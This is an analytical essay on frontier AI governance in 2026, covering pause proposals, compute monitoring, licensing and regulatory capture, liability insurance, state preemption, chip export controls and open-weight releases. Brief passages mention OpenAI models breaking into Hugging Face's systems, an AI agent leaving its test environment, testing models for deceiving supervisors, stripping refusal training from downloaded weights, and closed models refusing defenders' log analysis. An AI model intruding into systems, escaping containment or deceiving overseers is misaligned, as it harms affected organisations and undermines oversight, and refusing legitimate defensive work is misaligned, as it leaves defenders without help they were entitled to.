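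TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Freezing every country at its current level would preserve the American lead, so China has a reason to object even if it takes the danger seriously.

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements. An incident channel could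 help both countries respond to an accident, but none of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI.

### Checking compliance

An international pause would probably have to start with controls on compute. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are expensive and hard to hide. Carlsmith lists several ways to monitor or restrict compute, including inspections, chips that report their location, and hardware that limits or records what it is used for. If an agreement broke down, countries might threaten to attack a forbidden data centre, which would risk a war.

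Inspectors would never find every chip, and the chips they missed would become more useful as algorithms improved. Suppose the leading developer stops completely, while a hidden project has a fraction $s$ of its compute and keeps improving its algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the hidden project catches up after

$$8 \times \log_2(1/s) \text{ months}.$$

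A hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The estimate for the project with a tenth ranges from 17 months to nearly four years. These figures assume that the hidden project knows the leader's algorithms when the pause begins, and that its own research then goes as fast as the whole field's did before, which is generous to it.

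A fixed ceiling on training compute would weaken for the same reason. To hold capability steady, a ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to about $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ after two years. An agreement could schedule such reductions in advance, but the lower ceilings would gradually bring smaller companies and universities under the rules.

A limit could instead apply to what models can do. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to each successive piece of a text $N$ pieces long, its perplexity is

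$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower scores usually go with greater ability, and a capability limit would automatically account for better algorithms. But inspectors would have to test every model on the same text and make sure nobody had trained on it. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity would therefore need to be one test among several, as OpenAI proposes.

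### Deciding when to resume

Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each step up in capability, and regulators could revise the standards if an illicit project were catching up. Smaller steps would also limit the overhang, because developers would never have years of unused improvements to exploit at once.

Within one country, an approval process could work much like aircraft certification, with companies showing their evidence to a regulator that keeps it confidential. This would be much harder between rival countries. If an American company had to explain its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the methods would leak, and might fear that a secret Chinese project would use them. Sharing the methods openly would solve that problem, but the leading country would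 lose much of its lead. A freeze without approvals would also avoid the problem, but there would be no agreed way to resume development.

The agreement would also need a default for when its members can't agree. If the pause expires unless they renew it, one country can end it by refusing, even if AI is no safer. If it continues until they approve the next step, one country can block development indefinitely, and the others will eventually be tempted to leave. A compromise would be to let the ceiling on AI development rise slowly by default and require a new agreement to stop or speed up the rise.

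## Do licensing and pre-release approval protect the public or the largest companies?

A country can require companies to get approval before releasing models in its market, without needing a treaty. In the summer of 2026, the heads of rival companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all called for outside checks on frontier models. Supporters think these checks would keep dangerous models away from the public. Critics suspect that the largest companies would help write the rules and then benefit when smaller competitors struggled to meet them.

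### How approval would work

A developer would have to apply for approval once its model crossed a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a test of ability. Before release, the developer would hand over its safety evidence and give outside testers access to the model. The testers would check, for instance, whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen and whether it deceives the people supervising it. A regulator would then approve the model, approve it with conditions (such as sale only to vetted customers) or refuse. If refused, the developer could fix the problem and reapply, or appeal. The regulator would also need the power to withdraw approval, because users find faults that testers missed.

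Pre-release approval comes too late to prevent accidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack. A licence to train would apply earlier, but officials would have to judge a model before anybody knew what it could do.

Amodei's plan, published in June, is the closest to full licensing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with an agency that could block releases from the start. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, instead based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that is funded by the American stockbrokers it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. He wanted developers to submit models for testing voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass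 them to enter the US market. Altman based his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), his forum would set standards and offer the technology to countries and companies that followed them.

The US government already had a voluntary review, which President Trump ordered on 2 June in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) (Executive Order 14409). The table compares this review with the three proposals. Coin Insider is the source for the four test areas in Amodei's plan.

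| | Who or what it covers | What testers examine | Who decides | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Models above a compute threshold | Cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | A federal agency | The agency blocks or reverses the release |
| Hassabis | Models above benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | Cybersecurity, biological threats, deception and other high-risk areas | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nothing at first, later no release in the US |
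| Altman | Countries and companies that take part | Capabilities and risks | A US-led international forum | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
| Order 14409 | Models above a classified threshold | Cyber abilities | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count | Nothing |

Hassabis hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering one. Officials drafted an executive order, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The G7 governments were still only discussing Altman's forum when the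 proposal appeared on 1 July. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged those governments to accept the companies' offer but give civil society a role in it.

### A voluntary review with some force

Under Order 14409, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber abilities, so one that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

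Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present national security risks. The article also cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said neither term was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. This spares open-weight developers a delay, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed.

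More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release an AI review framework that officials had previewed to selected companies. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Small developers can't prepare for a test if they don't know the threshold.

The review is formally voluntary, but the government had already shown that it could hold up a release. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, and OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating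 a "de facto licensing regime" in private.

A formal licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal might protect small companies better than private negotiations with officials over each release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. As a partial fix, it proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the assessments and that the national standards institute publish the criteria.

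In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*). It therefore can't keep either competitors or dangerous models off the market.

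### The capture argument

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each company in an industry while costing each member of the public a few dollars, so the companies have much more reason to organise. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline and had not allowed in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

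That board controlled entry and fares. Certifying aircraft as safe was a separate job, so Stigler's example doesn't discredit the safety regime that Amodei wants to copy. But safety regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

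Similar dependence is likely in AI, because few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that expertise has become concentrated in the private sector and that access to models depends on the companies' consent. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to judge it leniently. The paper compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, whose reputation suffered in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies selling securities paid for the ratings. FINRA tries to guard against such conflicts of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, though these members can have conflicts too.

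The cost of approval can also favour large companies, even if every official is honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that approval costs each developer \$20 million a year regardless of sales, and that developers make a profit of 20% of revenue before paying it.

| Annual revenue | Approval cost as a share of revenue | Profit after approval |
|---|---|---|
| \$50 million | 40% | –\$10 million |
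| \$500 million | 4% | \$80 million |
| \$20 billion | 0.1% | \$3.98 billion |

A developer needs \$100 million in revenue to break even. The largest company could easily absorb the cost of compliance, and might gain if the smallest one closed. Delay also favors large companies, because they can sell their existing models during a 30-day review, while a start-up whose only product is under review may have nothing to sell.

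Supporters of licensing reply that the rules can exempt small companies. Hassabis would exempt every model behind the frontier, and state laws apply their main requirements only to developers with over \$500 million in revenue. A \$500 million threshold would spare the smallest company in the table, but it would also discourage growth just above that level. A developer with \$500 million in revenue would keep its full \$100 million profit, and would need \$600 million in revenue to make as much after paying for approval. A regulator could avoid this jump in cost by doing the tests itself and charging every developer 0.1% of revenue. The smallest company would pay \$50,000 and the largest \$20 million.

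A start-up that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model can probably raise another \$20 million for approval. But if the licensing threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, ordinary companies will need a licence too, and the cost of approval will become a serious barrier.

The large companies have not consistently asked for strict rules. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53, then in June 2026 called for compulsory testing before release and independent audits, according to The Decoder. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched in 2025 with more than \$100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave \$20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. If licensing clearly benefited the leading developers, they and their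 investors would be unlikely to spend so much on opposite sides. This doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a company can oppose regulation in general and still try to shape whatever rule it expects to pass.

There is much less evidence on what approval would cost. No American regulator has required approval for frontier models, so the \$20 million above could be far too high or too low. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up the quality-control system the AI Act requires for high-risk products would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That is a lot for a company with ten employees and trivial for a frontier developer, but it is little help in estimating the cost of searching a model for hidden aims. China requires public generative AI services to file with its internet regulator, which had registered 302 of them by the end of 2024, so approval need not leave only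 a few companies. But that process focuses heavily on forbidden content, which is easier to test for than the ability to cause a catastrophe.

Many Americans share the critics' suspicion. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% thought the industry's proposed rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In the same poll, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. These results are compatible, because people can want pre-release approval and still distrust the version the companies propose.

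Even if capture happened, licensing wouldn't necessarily backfire. Fewer developers could mean more concentrated power, but it might also weaken the race that leads them to cut corners, which would lower the risk of misalignment. But if the companies shaped the standards, approval could create false confidence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that only non-industry money should fund decisions about what counts as "safe", while companies pay for the shared testing equipment. They would also tie companies' multi-year funding commitments to guaranteed access to their models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

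### Liability, insurance and existing law

Governments could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Developers wouldn't have to wait for approval, and they would choose their own precautions, using better information than officials have. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth \$10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing \$100 billion of damage. The expected damage is \$100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only \$10 million. Halving the risk would prevent \$50 million of expected damage a year but save the developer only \$5 million, so it would refuse to spend \$40 million a year to do it.

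Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure the whole \$100 billion and the insurer charged the expected cost, the measure would cut the premium from \$100 million to \$50 million. But insurance can make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer charged the same premium whatever precautions the developer took, the developer would save nothing on insurance by adopting the measure.

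| | Saving to the developer from halving the risk | Would it spend \$40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | \$5 million | No |
| Premium that follows the risk | \$50 million | Yes |
| Flat premium | Nothing | No |

With a flat premium, compulsory insurance would backfire, because the developer would also skip a \$4 million measure that it would have bought without insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can help most where companies were previously taking too little care, for example because they couldn't pay for a disaster, were racing for market share or were overconfident. To do so, insurers must be able to monitor their customers and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Trout's evidence includes insurers who enforced safety codes and funded safety research, but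 also some who underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout expects mandatory insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the product's users, since customers already punish a company for many ordinary faults. The proposed rule would require only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, and would stop any of them from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Competition between insurers would then be less likely to push premiums too low for the real risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so may gain from such a rule, though that company didn't fund the research.

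Pricing remains difficult because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to show how often they happen. The damage in the example is also more than five times the American nuclear industry's pooled cover of roughly \$16 billion. No payment could compensate anyone for human extinction, so insurance can address that risk only indirectly, by making developers avoid smaller disasters with the same causes.

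Some opponents of new rules would rely on existing laws. Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Computer-crime laws cost honest developers almost nothing and don't require anyone to guess which model is dangerous. But they generally require that somebody meant to break in, so they apply much more readily to a person who uses a chatbot to commit a crime than to an AI agent that leaves its test environment without anyone intending it. Negligence law can reach careless developers, but only after the damage is done, and the victims must show what caused it.

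### Should federal law override the states?

Because Congress has passed no general AI law, any American licensing system would have to fit with existing state laws. Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing those laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would override, or pre-empt, state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would apply to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

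The case for overriding state laws is again about fixed costs. If a company with \$50 million in revenue has to spend \$200,000 to comply with each of ten state laws, it spends 4% of its revenue, compared with 0.4% for a single federal law that costs the same. A large company can keep a lawyer for every state. But this argument is weak for state laws on frontier models, because they closely resemble each other and exempt smaller developers from their main duties. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), written on behalf of OpenAI, even presents these laws as steps towards a national standard. The argument is much stronger for the many state rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, because small companies do sell these products and the rules may differ from state to state.

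The argument against overriding state AI laws is that Congress could remove their protections without putting anything as strong in their place. A safety group told Roll Call that the Trahan–Obernolte draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States also couldn't respond for three years, a long time in this field, to an accident that the federal law hadn't anticipated. States noticed the problem before Congress acted, and they can try different rules and copy those that work.

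Most voters want states to be able to regulate AI. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), half wanted states to act until Congress passes federal rules, 20% wanted states to keep setting their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. If EPIC is right, whether to override those laws is up to Congress.

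Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the November elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. President Trump could veto a strict bill, which Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees as an opening for light federal rules. A light federal law that left state laws in place could add some protection at little risk. If Congress also wanted to override state laws, it could limit the loss of protection by delaying the override until the federal duties are in force and restricting it to the dangers those duties cover.

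## Should governments limit who gets advanced chips and model weights?

Besides licensing which models a company may release, governments can limit who gets the technology. Export controls keep advanced chips from rival countries, and limits on open-weight models would stop developers from publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters. The rationale for both is that if fewer people and governments hold a dangerous capability, there are fewer chances for misuse, and those who hold it have fewer rivals and less pressure to race.

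Suppose each of $n$ holders independently has a chance $p$ of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the risk is about 5% with five holders, 39% with fifty and 99% with five hundred. But holders can also defend themselves and each other. If having five hundred holders improved defences enough to lower $p$ to 0.01%, the total risk would again be about 5%. Supporters of open models think wide access helps defenders a great deal, while supporters of limits doubt it helps enough. The formula also leaves out concentration of power, since five careful holders might never cause an accident and still dominate everyone else.

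### What the US chip rules cover

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The table shows how the rules have changed. It draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

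| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls begin on advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
| November 2023 | Companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they take delivery |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing for chips and controls some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
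| January 2026 | Officials start reviewing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| May 2026 | Officials confirm that the 2023 requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| November 2026 | Controls extend to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries |

Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might end up in China. Data centres abroad must identify the users they serve in restricted countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

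Most of these changes close workarounds to earlier restrictions. Renting chips was generally legal, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called it "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import them. Companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, one industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the year before the May guidance.

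### How much computing power China has

Despite these routes, China has much less compute than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of the world's 20 million.

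The estimates are uncertain because much of this compute is hidden. Epoch AI counted allegations covering almost 300,000 H100 equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. Trade records also suggest diversion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of exports to China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute.

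Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how hard it is to count chips. It imported at least 136,000 of them, and Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find about 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald describes several other little-known companies that ordered far more chips than they had any clear use for.

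Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures might suggest. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Both can be right because progress is fast and leading models have similar scores on many tests, so a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

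A rough calculation shows what lag to expect from compute alone. Assume that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the estimate used earlier for a pause, and that each country's stock of compute doubles every nine months, which is how fast Epoch AI finds that new global capacity is growing. Together these make effective compute double about every 4.2 months. A country with less compute but equally good algorithms then lags by

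$$4.2 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{leader's compute}}{\text{follower's compute}}\right) \text{ months}.$$

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which would put Chinese models about a year behind American ones. The measured lag is shorter, partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and learn from published research. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic, which wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, says distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.

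On the same assumptions, each halving of China's compute adds about four months to its lag. The extra time helps a government that wants more safety work only if American companies use it for that work instead of racing each other. MichaelDickens acknowledges that these companies face pressure mostly from other American companies, and export controls don't reduce that pressure.

Export controls also don't explain the whole gap. According to the same Stanford report, private AI investment was \$285.9 billion in the United States and \$12.4 billion in China, so American companies would probably have had much more compute than Chinese ones even without controls, though nobody knows how much more.

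### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips, which gives Chinese chipmakers the customers and experience they need to catch up. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China's chip production sped up as American controls tightened, and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5, a large open-weight model, entirely on Huawei chips, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate AI server sales in China as Nvidia retreated.

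MichaelDickens calls this argument too clever and replies that "making things harder does not make things easier". That is a good starting assumption, though tariffs have sometimes helped a young industry by guaranteeing it customers. Controls would increase China's compute only if they led China to produce more additional chips than they kept out.

The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to one million H200-class chips into China, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. If Chinese companies would have bought all of them, blocking the sales would have left China with less compute in 2026, even if China would have made no chips of its own without the controls.

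But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, equal to about 16% of domestic output in computing power. If China would never have bought more than that, a ban that raised domestic output by just over 16% would have backfired. The low figure may reflect slow American licensing, a Chinese preference for home-made chips, or both. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that allowing H200 sales had weakened China's drive to make its own chips. This suggests that the drive no longer depends much on US policy, so tightening the controls might not strengthen it much either.

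Extra demand also can't remove every obstacle. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in November that no Chinese maker produced it in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own without naming a supplier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei's next AI chip is due in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best.

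The controls have probably reduced China's compute so far. They could still backfire over a decade or more if a protected home market helps Chinese companies solve the memory problem and those companies then sell chips to countries that Washington wants to restrict. People who expect dangerous AI sooner have less reason to worry about this.

A few days before the government issued the November rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, supported some restrictions on China but opposed stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The United States can monitor rented chips and cut off access almost instantly, and Chinese companies that can rent them have slightly less reason to switch to Chinese-made chips. This matters for safety because an agreement to slow down AI would need inspectors to know where the compute is. But a government can monitor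 a data centre and still learn little about what a customer is training there. If rented chips make up a large part of China's compute, allowing rentals also undoes much of what the other controls achieve.

The November rule seems to have had some effect already. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. This makes the rule a fairly good test of whether controls backfire. If smuggled and rented chips are half of China's compute and the rule removed all of them, China's remaining compute would have to double, on top of its normal growth, to make up the loss. Forecasters could publish estimates now of how many chips China would have made without the rule, then compare them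 with actual output in 2028.

### Cooperation on safety

Export controls might also make China less willing to cooperate on AI safety. A reader replying to MichaelDickens called this their main downside, because the hostility they create makes any agreement harder to reach. MichaelDickens expects the controls to make a pause easier to coordinate, since there should be fewer serious competitors. Both effects could occur together, because a country that is far behind can do less to spoil an agreement but has more reason to suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind. China reacted with that suspicion to the September proposal to pace development.

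Events in 2026 give only weak evidence about whether the controls hinder US-China agreement on AI safety. The Trump administration issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and he and President Xi still discussed AI guardrails in Shenzhen. The controls evidently didn't stop the two governments from talking, but they may have prevented a stronger agreement, or they may have given Washington something to offer in exchange for one. Diplomats' accounts of what China asked for, and whether it ever offered safety commitments in return for chips, would be better evidence than the number of meetings.

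### Why a release is permanent

The November rule also deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had already decided not to enforce. Export law can still apply to closed models, as it did in the June order against two Anthropic models, but American developers remain free to publish weights.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious accounts and closing them. If users get around these safeguards, the company can change the model the same day or withdraw it.

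Filters, monitoring and refusal training don't work well once a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters, and the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also train it further, which can undo its refusal training. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. A model that never learned a dangerous skill is safer to publish because an attacker has less to uncover. However, it is difficult to leave out one skill without losing useful related ones, and a user with the right data could try to train the model in the missing skill.

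Even committed supporters of open models accept that publication is hard to reverse. The disagreement is about whether the benefits outweigh it.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model's release led technology companies to write to Washington. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

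Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter, which is dated 24 July. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Google, OpenAI and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatory organisations as of 3 August.

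The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibiting them. Universities and small companies can build on an open model without paying to train one, and customers can keep their data on their own computers and avoid depending on a single supplier. Outside researchers can examine the model itself, not just its answers. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure and leaves a handful of companies in control of critical technology. This concentration of power is probably the hardest objection for supporters of limits to answer. A rule that reserved the best models for a few developers would reduce both the number of people who could misuse them and the number who could resist those developers.

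A real case supports the argument about defence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. The models' security rules blocked the requests, so the company used open models that it could run itself, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Safeguards can therefore hinder defenders responding to an attack. Closed-model companies could fix much of the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

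In its reply, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban. It agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It gave the example of biology, where an attacker might act quickly while a defence takes years. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, so the balance between attackers and defenders may well be different for hacking.

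Companies in this dispute have a commercial stake in its outcome. Axios observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they have. Yet OpenAI and Google signed a letter that seems to go against this interest. OpenAI also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* a few days later, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter and the endorsement can be reconciled, but not easily if both apply to the most powerful models, because nobody can slow down people who have already downloaded one.

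### Added risk

The risk added by releasing a model's weights, often called marginal risk, is the harm expected if the developer releases them minus the harm expected if it doesn't. Estimating it requires accounting for what people can already do with search engines, closed models and the open models that anyone can download.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a serious cyberattack each year, and 10 would succeed without AI, 28 with the best existing open model, and 30 with a new open model. A critic can correctly say that the new model triples the number of successful attacks compared with having no AI, while a supporter can correctly say that releasing it adds only two. The supporter's number is the right one for deciding whether to release the new model, because nobody can recall the older one.

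A government deciding whether to limit open weights in general should compare a world with all the releases to a world without the ones it could prevent. The added risk from a single release is the wrong measure for this decision because small increases add up. If ten developers each publish a slightly better model, and each release adds two successful attacks a year, the yearly total rises by 20 even though no single release looks dangerous. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

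### What a limit achieves when others release

The US government can't prevent most open-weight model releases, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The difference in ability is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The effect of a US ban on publishing the weights of frontier models would depend on what American developers would otherwise publish. If they would have published their best models at once, the ban would keep attackers about four months behind the frontier. Defenders with access to the closed models could use that time to find and fix flaws in their software. If they would have published only models no better than open Chinese models, the ban would withhold almost nothing from attackers. The second case is closer to the present situation, because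 American companies already keep most of their best models closed.

The ban would still do some harm. Customers who want to run a model themselves would turn to Chinese ones, as many already have. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from a negligible share of traffic to a majority. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, since big companies often buy directly from a developer, but the shift shows that customers can switch easily. Switching does more harm if the Chinese models are less safe. Weaker refusals make little difference to a determined attacker, who can remove them from either country's models. Hidden flaws are a greater concern, because ordinary businesses would build on models whose training American regulators couldn't inspect.

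Banning Americans from using Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition because, as Anthropic points out, the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Washington had not imposed such a ban by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which describes a narrower response of procurement bans and technical defences against distillation.

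Chip controls affect how much a limit on open weights can achieve. If the controls put Chinese developers a year behind, American limits would withhold a frontier capability for a year instead of four months. If Chinese developers caught up completely, the limits would withhold nothing. Someone could therefore reasonably make their support for limits on open weights depend on whether the chip controls work.

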